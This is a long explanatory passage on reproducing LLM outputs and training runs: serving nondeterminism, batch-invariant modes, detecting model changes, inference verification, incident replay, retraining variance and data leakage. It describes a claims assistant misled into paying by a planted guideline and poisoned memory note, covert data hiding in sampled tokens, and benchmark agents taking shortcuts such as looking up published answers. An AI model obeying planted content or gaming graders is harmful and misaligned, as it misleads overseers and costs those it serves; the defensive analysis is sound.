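Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose the claims assistant is about to write either "pay", with a score of 3, or "refer", with a score of 2. At temperature 1, it has a 73% chance of writing "pay". The chance rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. The formula doesn't work at temperature 0, so the software picks the token with the highest score every time.

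A seed makes the random choice repeatable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) explains that most modern serving software draws a random number for each candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds the result to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "pay" has a score of 3 and "refer" has a score of 2. If their random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5, the totals at temperature 1 are 3.2 and 3.5, so the assistant writes "refer". The same seed produces the same random numbers, so the assistant should write "refer" next time too.

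Either temperature zero or a fixed seed should therefore give the same answer every time if the scores stay the same, but in practice the scores vary slightly.

### Why the order of additions matters

Each score comes from very long sums, and computers round as they add. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers from there to 512. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly between 256 and 258, and under the usual rule for ties the computer rounds it down to 256. The order of the additions therefore changes the result:

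(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models usually add numbers in a more precise 32-bit format and convert the total to bfloat16 afterwards. This makes the rounding errors much smaller, but 32-bit additions still involve rounding.

Such small errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run with the same input, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 2.6 million token choices. In about 1% of them, the first choice was at most about 10% more likely than the second.

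One changed token can change everything after it, because the model continues from its own earlier text. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing between runs, a 20-token decision will change about 2% of the time and a 1,000-token explanation about 63% of the time. Outputs from models that reason at length before they answer are therefore especially hard to reproduce.

### Why the answer depends on how busy the server is

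Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that different outputs from the same input rarely come from the unpredictable order in which a GPU's thousands of small processors may finish their work. Many engineers used to blame this ordering, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

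The same input can produce different outputs mainly because a server processes requests in batches. When only a few requests are waiting, the software may split each long sum into several parts to keep all the processors busy. When many are waiting, one processor can add up a whole sum by itself. Batch size can therefore change the order of additions and, with it, the result. Customers can't control batch size because it depends on how many other people are using the service. A system is batch-invariant if batch size does not affect its results.

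To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so different wording isn't necessarily a mistake.

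The company then rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

The content of other customers' requests usually doesn't affect a model's output. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) changed the other texts in a batch and found that only their number affected the output. Karvonen and colleagues note a possible exception in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. If those parts have limited capacity, other requests can affect which ones a token reaches.

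A repeatability test on a quiet server can therefore mislead the insurer. Twenty reruns of a claim at midnight may all agree because each one was alone in its batch, while the same claim gets varying answers on a busy server at noon. The insurer should run the test alongside a realistic number of other claims.

### How much it changes a test score

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They report that accuracy varied by up to 9%. This is one reasoning model's standard deviation across the 12 setups on the 30 AIME questions, or fewer than three questions. On a test with 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one percentage point. The length of its AIME answers varied by around 9,000 tokens, which matters to anyone who pays by the token.

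The researchers recommend either sampling many times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars, or using temperature zero and doing all calculations in 32 bits. With 32-bit calculations, the texts differed between setups on only 2.2% of the 500 problems, compared with more than 90% in bfloat16. But this doubles memory use and running time, so the researchers developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and the texts differed on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

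Averaging many runs is enough if the insurer only wants to know how accurate its assistant is, but it doesn't help an investigator recreate one particular answer.

### What serving software can do in 2026

Batch invariance is now a setting in the two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's version, described in *Batch Invariance*, is still in beta and supports NVIDIA chips from the A100 generation onwards and some AMD and Intel chips. It previously required an H100 or newer. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that also works when the model samples at random. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines for both training and using a Chinese model, and reports very little loss of speed.

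Switching the mode on doesn't guarantee identical results for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the exact bits of the token scores while varying the batch size, how the server split the prompt, and whether it reused earlier work. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, the four vLLM and SGLang configurations they tried passed only 209 to 447, though a mismatch in the bits doesn't always change the text. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so an insurer should check that list before relying on the mode.

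Estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a system vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34% slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. At moderate load, SGLang's mode took roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant routines can reduce a server's total output by up to 74%.

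Several newer designs try to avoid most of this cost:

- *CoRun* leaves most of the fast routines alone and fills up each batch to a fixed size.
- *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly, checks it with a fixed order of additions and redoes any part that differs. Under the usual approach, a single request that needed exact repetition cut the output of a server handling 11 requests by 56%.
- Detent keeps the fast routines but stops the server from choosing between them according to batch size. It took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. However, Xin and colleagues had to tune it to the expected traffic, and in one case settings meant for different traffic took more than four times as long as the right ones.

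Changing the hardware can still change the output. A batch-invariant mode may give different results when the number of GPUs changes, a problem studied in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and test, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPU types. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less. Cooper and colleagues' own method, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of additions. With it, one problem still produced different text, though the final answer was the same, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Nobody has yet shown that ReproFuse works across chips from different manufacturers. Image generators have the same batch problem, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no tested fix for them.

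### Same score, same text or same bits

An organisation needs to decide whether it wants the same text, the same final answer or only the same overall accuracy each time. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so someone checking only the score would not have noticed that most of the texts had changed.

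| Level | What to fix | What to record | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | Model version, instructions, test items, answer key, grader, temperature and number of runs | Every answer, the score and its interval | Wording, and some individual decisions |
| Same text | All of the above, plus the seed, full input, documents, tool replies, date, filters, serving software, and type and number of chips, with a batch-invariant mode switched on | The raw output and every fixed value | Tiny differences in token scores |
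| Same bits | All of the above, plus the exact weight files, the division of work among chips, and every software version and custom routine | The batch size at each step if the mode isn't batch-invariant, and a hash of the model's internal values | Nothing in the calculation, although the answer may be wrong |

The last row draws on Cankaya, who obtained identical bits from ordinary serving software without any special mode. This required the same GPU type, weights, division of work, software and batch size. Two physical cards of the same type gave identical results. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order the processors finished.

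### When something outside the model changes

An insurer that fixes all its own settings can still get a different answer because a supplier has changed something. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, compression, new system instructions, different GPUs and requests sent to a wrongly configured server.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per model every 14 months. They found none in 19 OpenAI models, but about two a year per model at the supplier Fireworks. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable. None of the suppliers they contacted confirmed a change. Two declined to give details and two did not reply.

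Some changes have caused obvious harm. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. In 2025, the chatbot Grok also ran with altered instructions three times on the social network X, and its developer blamed rogue employees for two of these changes.

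A prompt may vary between runs even if nobody edits it. The standard template for Llama 3.2, for example, inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, the date change alone altered the model's output on up to 37.6% of the problems. This looked like a hardware fault until they held the date constant.

Web pages and tools cause the same problem. Suppose the claims assistant looked up the price of a windscreen in June and found €310, but the page now shows €345. A rerun may reach a different decision even though the model has not changed, unless the insurer replays the tool's logged output.

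### Detecting a changed model

The insurer can't simply check whether two answers are identical, because they may differ even if the supplier has changed nothing. It needs to know whether the difference is larger than usual. Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test, which works as follows:

1. Send the model a fixed prompt ten times. They use the single letter "x". Each time, record the logarithm of the probability of each likely first token.
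2. Do the same again later.
3. Average the values for each token in each period, and calculate the mean difference between the two periods.
4. Mix all 20 results together, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate the difference again. Repeat this 1,000 times.

If only four of the 1,000 random splits give a difference larger than the real one, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model has probably changed. The method can detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

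The test needs a supplier that reveals token probabilities, and only 23% of the hosted models that Chauvin and colleagues tried on the OpenRouter marketplace did so. The test doesn't identify the cause of a change, and a dishonest supplier could recognise the test prompt and answer it with the old model. When the researchers monitored real services, they used a much stricter threshold to avoid frequent false alarms from hourly tests.

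Without token probabilities, the insurer can compare the assistant's decisions instead. Borderline claims are the most useful for this, because a small change in the model may never affect the decision on a clear one. If the assistant approved a test claim in 50 of 100 runs last month and approves it in 70 of 100 today, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Checking a served model by rerunning it

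A change test shows that a service has changed. An auditor can check whether a particular answer came from the right model by rerunning the input on a trusted copy and comparing the outputs. The auditor needs the input, the output, the seed and the weights, so this method suits open-weight models or suppliers that give the auditor access.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a faster check than having the trusted copy write the answer again. The copy reads the whole text in one pass, and the auditor checks whether it would have chosen the same token at each position. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched when the supplier had used the right model and settings. If a supplier had secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits to save money, the auditor could detect it within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens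 to detect, and a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 sometimes couldn't be detected when the auditor had to allow for different types of GPU.

This check is hard to cheat when the auditor knows the seed. Without it, an auditor can only judge whether each token was plausible. Karvonen and colleagues defeated a check of that kind by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average results looked normal, but the same method failed when the auditor knew the seed. If the check tolerates any mismatches, an insider could still hide stolen data in the choice of mismatched tokens, up to 17 bits in each one if the vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens.

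Comparing exact bits would close this gap. Cankaya wrote a program that predicts every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, so an auditor might not need the same hardware. The auditor can also check a random sample of the supplier's records. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Random checks will probably miss tampering with a single payment, so the insurer should always rerun suspicious claims. A rerun won't detect a backdoor that is in both the trusted copy and the served model.

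### Replaying an incident

Suppose on 15 June the claims assistant paid €840 for a new bumper, although the photographs show only a scratch. Its log shows it had retrieved the planted guideline about one repair shop. It had also read a note, saved to its memory a week earlier, that invoices from this shop need no photographs. The insurer runs an open-weight model on its own computers in a batch-invariant mode, at temperature 0.7, and records every seed.

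1. **Build a safe copy.** Staff load the version of the model in use on 15 June onto an isolated machine with the same chips and software, and check its hash. A small program replaces the tools and returns the recorded replies, so the replay can't send money.
2. **Restore the input.** They load that day's instructions, the invoice, the photographs, the retrieved passages and the memory note. They also set the date to 15 June.
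3. **Repeat the original run.** With the recorded seed, the text should match word for word. If it doesn't, they look at the first token that differs. A near tie there suggests rounding. If one token was far ahead, part of the record is probably wrong or missing, and they should find it before continuing.
4. **Remove the suspects.** They take out the guideline, the note, and then both, and run each version 50 times with the same 50 seeds.

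The last step might give these illustrative results:

| What the assistant sees | Payments in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 48 |
| Guideline removed | 30 |
| Memory note removed | 47 |
| Both removed | 2 |

The memory note is enough to cause most of the payments even without the guideline. When only the guideline was deleted, the assistant still paid this claim in 30 of 50 runs. Someone who tested only the note would wrongly conclude that it was harmless, because removing it while the guideline remained made almost no difference. The two payments in the last row may reflect the assistant's normal error rate for this claim, which is estimated from the 50 runs to be between 1% and 13%.

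Fifty runs are necessary because removing a passage changes the prompt's meaning, shortens it, and alters the calculations that follow, so a single changed answer could be due to chance. If the assistant makes a tool call that isn't in the log, there is no recorded reply to give it, so staff have to stop that run or connect a test copy of the database.

With a hosted model, the insurer usually can't complete the third step because it doesn't control the hardware or the batch size. It can still compare repeated runs with and without each suspected cause, as long as the supplier offers the same version.

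### When exact repetition is worth its cost

Exact repetition takes little extra computing for a system as small as the claims assistant. If each of its 400 daily claims takes 20 seconds of computing and the batch-invariant mode doubles that, the insurer needs a little over two extra hours of computing a day. A company with 1,000 busy GPUs would need about 340 more to make up for a 34% slowdown. It may prefer to store every output and use exact repetition only for decisions about money, health or legal rights. It has to choose those decisions in advance, because switching the mode on after an incident won't recreate an answer that the standard software produced.

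Exact repetition also makes a restored system easier to check. If the insurer had run both versions of its assistant in this mode, with the same seeds and inputs, none of the 65 changed results could have come from differences in batch size. Even one changed answer would have shown that the two systems differed.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects that forcing a model to give one answer hides how widely its behaviour can vary. This is a good reason not to test only at temperature zero. If the assistant gives "pay" a 51% chance and "refer" 49%, it will pay every time at temperature zero, and the log will show perfect consistency even though the two answers were almost equally likely. Fixed settings can also make a security test meaningless. The insurer requires 300 runs of each doctored document without a wrong approval, but 300 identical runs provide no more evidence than one. The insurer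 has to vary the seed at the temperature the live system will use, or reword the document if that temperature is zero.

As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, a deterministic system can still be wrong. If the assistant reads the German amount "1.200,00" on an invoice as €1.20, it will underpay the customer in every run, and only checking the output against the invoice will reveal the mistake.

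## Reproducing training runs and published results

Fixed seeds and batch-invariant software can make a finished model repeat its answers, but training is harder to repeat. The same data and code nearly always produce a different model the second time, even if the average score barely changes. An insurer that retrains its claims assistant after a breach therefore has a new model to test. Published research results can also be hard to reproduce, and a rerun that gives the same number may only have repeated the original mistake.

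### What differs in a second training run

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples. Two runs can differ in at least five ways:

- **Starting weights.** A different seed gives the model a different starting point.
- **Data order.** The seed usually also decides which examples the model sees first.
- **Hardware arithmetic.** GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order. *DASH* (2026) repeated one calculation of the weight adjustments ten times with identical inputs. The largest deviations averaged 0.0002 to 0.0005 with ordinary routines and zero with fixed-order ones.
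- **Software versions.** An update may use a different routine or shuffle the data differently.
- **The model's own outputs.** In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just written, so one different answer changes what it learns next. Many systems also write the answers with one program and calculate the adjustments with another. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text, which affects the learning, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out.

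Controlling only some of these sources of randomness doesn't help much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small models five times for each kind of randomness and compared their final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and added up, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only rough estimates, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that even the tiny differences in arithmetic can lead to meaningfully different models.

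### How far apart the models end up

*PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, compared 50 pretraining runs of small models of a 2023 design, ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs in which the loss had suddenly jumped. But models of the same size often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a test with four equally common answers, that means choosing the same answer about 63% of the time.

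Repeating the training of larger models is expensive. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights, but most teams manage three runs at most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated pretraining, while *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) and *MLToolBench* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a very small Turkish model.

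| Source | Weights in the model | Result of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* | 3 billion | Average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | Standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points on a programming test |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | Standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less on the same test |
| *MLToolBench* | 35 billion | Success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% |
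| *ufakzeka-1* | 151 million | 3, 9 and 18 failures in 50 trials of one release test |

The larger models look more stable, but three runs are weak evidence. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 points. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) offers some support for the pattern. Late in training, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike across seeds, while the smaller models' predictions never did.

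Average scores can also hide large differences. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an extreme example in which two fine-tuned models both scored 60% but made the same prediction on only 20% of items. Measures of behaviour may vary more than accuracy does. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), scores for cognitive biases changed more from seed to seed than scores on a general knowledge test. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model with the same reward on three seeds and measured effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on its behaviour, so a study that used only one seed could have found an effect in either direction.

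The usual error bar doesn't include variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a test of 1,000 questions, with a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way, and found that the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large. An insurer that tests the exact model it will use can still rely on the usual error bar. It needs several training runs only when someone claims that one training method is better than another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sensibly says that one run can be enough to show that a method is faster, provided the timing is repeated, but not to show that it raises accuracy by two points.

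A team that can train a model only once can still get a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs by comparing checkpoints from that run. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with about a billion weights each, changing the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Tests whose scores varied more between runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run. On one set of science questions, scores for the last 30 checkpoints differed by up to 1.7 points, so if a supplier reports only the best of them, that score is partly due to luck.

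### Testing a retrained model

A rollback restores the same weights, so their earlier test results still apply if the rest of the system is unchanged, but retraining produces different weights. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its model again on cleaned data, and accuracy normally varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Even if the cleaned data is just as good as the old data, the new model has an 8% chance of losing more than the 2 points of accuracy permitted in the earlier comparison.

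If that happens, the insurer can train two more models and keep the best of the three. It should use one set of claims to choose the model and another to measure its performance, because the highest of three scores is partly due to luck. If all three models are worse than the old one, the cleaning probably removed something useful.

A good accuracy score doesn't show that the old security test results still apply to the new model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining can change which harmful requests a model refuses, even with the same data and seed, and that a new run may therefore need its own safety tests. The insurer should therefore repeat the 300 runs of each doctored document, check the confidence scores again and look for new kinds of error before the assistant begins its staged return to service.

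### What exact retraining takes

Exact retraining means ending up with the same weights, bit for bit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a model designed so that anyone can check its pretraining in this way. Its developer, the company Gensyn, had to remove several sources of variation:

1. Every chip adds numbers in the same order, and the computers combine their results in a fixed order too.
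2. Every chip rounds in the same way when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some normally round once and others twice.
3. Numbers extremely close to zero become zero everywhere, because Apple's graphics chips treat them that way.
4. The software calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence, so splitting the work differently has no effect.
5. The order of the training text doesn't depend on how many GPUs are running.

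Training the model, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days on 48 H100 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues report that the system took about five times as long as well-optimised standard software, but they measured this without the hash that the system calculated at every step to record its state. At the speed they report for the standard software, the training would have taken about four days, so the real run took almost seven times as long.

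The model also scored worse than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, averaging 25.4 against 31.9 on a set of tests. The main reason is probably that it was trained on only a tenth as much text.

Gensyn has released the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program that recalculates any single step on an ordinary computer, so nobody has to repeat the whole run alone. If a dishonest developer had altered 80 of the 80,957 steps, an auditor who checked 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A single altered step would probably go undetected, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to cover the whole run between them. A successful audit shows that the developer used the declared data, but that data could still be poisoned.

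| What the developer publishes | Examples | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Claude, Gemini | Test its answers |
| Weights | Qwen, Kimi, GLM | Run and fine-tune the same model |
| Weights, data and training recipe | OLMo, Apertus, Marin, Pythia | Train a similar model |
| All of these, plus reproducible arithmetic and a hash for every step | Open-1B | Recalculate any pretraining step exactly |

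Repeating a run is easier on the developer's own type of hardware. The low-overhead routines in *DeepSeek-V4* allow this and also help engineers find the cause of a sudden jump in the loss. Reinforcement learning can be exactly repeatable too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a repeatable implementation by SGLang's developers and calls bit-exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem".

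For most organisations, exact retraining is best used for fine-tuning. If the insurer's fine-tuning run takes four hours, even a fivefold slowdown adds only 16 hours. Exact retraining lets an auditor confirm that the approved data and starting checkpoint produced the model in service.

### Why published results fail

An insurer may choose a model or a fraud detection method because of a published result. In some fields, more than half of results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026).

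Missing or broken files are the most obvious cause of failed reproductions. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) asked experienced people to reproduce results from 20 papers. For four of the papers, they could not fully work around missing or broken files, but an AI agent could. Old software causes similar problems because a program may need a package version that no longer installs.

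Undisclosed tuning is harder to spot. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of trying ten random seeds and reporting only the best result. This raised AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by an average of 0.045, and inflated it on 92% of the datasets. Most of the gain was luck, and it disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows.

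A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. In 2017, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom carefully tuned the LSTM, a language model design from the 1990s, and found that it outperformed newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it. Earlier comparisons had mostly used badly tuned LSTMs.

Results that depend on a closed model can become impossible to check. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about 100 papers. It restored access for researchers after complaints, but other scientists can't count on getting access back.

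### How leakage makes a model look good

Leakage means a model, or the people building it, used information that would not be available in practice. Most often, test data influences training. For example, if the same damaged car appears in both the training and test claims, the assistant can score well by memorizing it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* is the best-known survey of the problem. The 2023 journal version listed 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, including 156 of the 171 law papers and 48 of the 71 clinical epidemiology papers that reviewers checked.

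These figures don't show how common leakage is across all of science, since the survey combines reviews that looked for errors in particular fields. The total is almost certainly too low, because nobody has checked most papers. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls it a vast underestimate.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined four papers that claimed complex models could predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Another used variables that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four.

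Leakage can give a model a perfect score on data that is pure noise. Suppose an insurer has eight past claims, each marked "fraud" or "honest", and 1,000 columns of data about them. A separate coin toss decides each label and each entry in the columns, so the columns can't predict the labels.

- **Wrong order.** The analyst first looks for columns that match all eight labels. The chance for each column is 1 in 256, so about four of the 1,000 will match. The analyst picks one, then sets aside two claims as a test. The column gets both right, for an accuracy of 100%.
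- **Right order.** The analyst sets aside two claims first, then looks for columns that match the other six. About 16 will. The analyst picks one, and on the two test claims it is right half the time on average.

The columns are the same in both cases. In the first, the analyst used the test labels to choose the column, so the test could not fail.

Using test data to choose a model's inputs can make random data look predictive. scikit-learn's *common pitfalls*, a guide for users of a popular machine-learning library, generates 200 cases with 10,000 random columns and keeps the 25 columns that best match the labels. Choosing them before splitting the data into training and test cases gives an accuracy of 76%, while choosing them afterwards, from the training cases alone, gives 50%. Guessing would reach 76% on the 50 test cases less than once in 1,000 attempts, so an ordinary significance test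 would wrongly support the result.

Some kinds of leakage do much more damage than others. Roth compared correct and incorrect procedures on up to 2,047 datasets:

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Using all the data to put columns on a common scale | 0.005 at most |
| Choosing columns before the split, in a typical dataset | Negligible |
| The same, with many columns for each case | 0.018 |
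| Splitting at random when the task is to predict the future and conditions change | 0.023 |
| Choosing among several models by their test scores | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | 0.045 |

Averages can also hide differences between datasets. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), choosing columns too early added about five points on two small datasets and almost nothing on a third. Roth's datasets are tables with unrelated rows, so the ranking may not apply to text or photographs. The safest rule is to split the data before doing anything else. For insurance claims, all photographs and invoices from one claim should go on the same side of the split, and the test claims should be newer than the training claims.

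### Have checklists and artifact review helped?

Conferences and journals have tried to prevent these failures by asking for more documentation. In 2019, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and encouraged authors to submit code. Pineau and colleagues found that about 75% of accepted papers came with code, up from about half the year before, though this doesn't show how much of the code worked.

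Peer review can miss serious errors. In 2023, researchers found leakage in a 2020 *Nature* paper on cancer that had been cited more than 600 times, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. REFORMS is a checklist on which authors explain, among other things, how they kept training and test data apart. Kapoor and Narayanan had already proposed a similar form, the model info sheet, which they argue would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war papers.

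Critics object that an author can satisfy a checklist by ticking "code available" and uploading a program that doesn't run. Raff's 2019 study supports part of this criticism. He tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. His success rate did not differ significantly between papers with and without released code, but it was much higher when the authors answered his questions. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves acknowledge that their form can't prevent false claims and that checking it requires working code and data.

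Artifact review answers the objection better, because reviewers run the code. The Association for Computing Machinery, which organises many computing conferences, awards separate badges for materials that are available, for materials that work, and for results that another team has reproduced. An insurer should ask which badge a paper has, because the first doesn't show that the code runs. Even the third doesn't rule out leakage, since the incorrect version of the scikit-learn example gives 76% every time someone runs it with the same seed.

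### AI agents that reproduce papers

Running other people's code is slow, which is one reason reviewers seldom do it. AI agents can now do much of it. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can obtain particular results from a paper's code and data. In 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark, and several GPT agents solved 38. Two GPT agents solved every task in a set of 19 from fields such as physics and economics.

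The scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the 39 tasks with one scaffold and 51% with another. Agents that repaired the specific fault in a program succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program.

Agents can also score well by taking shortcuts. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 tasks of the original test and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already sitting in a saved file. In one failed attempt, an agent searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted the wrong figure. If it had found the right one, a grader that checked only the answer would have given it full marks. People therefore need to read the log of commands as well as the answer. The agents' confidence doesn't help people choose which logs to read first. Five GPT agents succeeded 93% of the time but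 reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much time agents save. Five of the researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from the 20 papers, half with GPT-5.4 and half without any generative AI. The attempts without AI took 2.1 times as long. The true saving is probably larger, because five of these 25 attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of those with GPT-5.4 did. The agent did all the work itself in 19 of the 25 attempts that used it. However, the sample is small, and the study didn't establish whether each reproduced result was correct.

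Other tests ask for more than rerunning code:

- **PaperBench** asks agents to rebuild machine-learning papers from scratch, and the papers' authors helped to write the marking scheme, as *NatureBench* (2026) explains. The best agent earned 21% at its launch in April 2025, a figure too old to describe current agents.
- **ReplicatorBench** has 39 tasks from the social and behavioural sciences. Agents must find new data and test the original claim again (*ReplicatorBench*, 2026), which makes it a test of replication.

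CORE-Bench's tasks also come from projects that people had already managed to run, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that agents can reproduce 100% of papers. An agent that perfectly reruns an analysis with data leakage will confirm a false result. Reviewers should therefore also ask the agent to check how the authors split the data and whether information leaked between the training and test sets.

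### The minimum package

Before relying on a supplier's or researcher's result, the insurer should ask for the following:

| Item | What it should contain | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights and their hash, or a hosted model's full version name and withdrawal date | Compare the hash, or run a few fixed test claims |
| Data | The training and test data, or their sources, dates and method of splitting if they are confidential | Look for duplicates across the split |
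| Code | Everything needed to produce the main result, with software versions and hardware | Someone who didn't write it runs it on a clean computer |
| Training record | Starting checkpoint, seeds, data order and settings | Match it to the model in service |
| All attempts | How many models, settings and seeds the team tried, with every score | Compare the best score with the average |
| Baseline | A simple method, tuned with the same effort | Run it on the insurer's own claims |
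| Raw outputs | The answer to every test item | Recalculate the score |
| Tolerance | How far a rerun may differ, fixed in advance | Apply it to the rerun |

A supplier of a closed model will usually refuse to hand over the weights and training data. It can still provide the raw outputs, the baseline and the list of attempts, and let an independent auditor inspect the rest. If it refuses those too, the insurer should ignore the published figure and rely on its own test.

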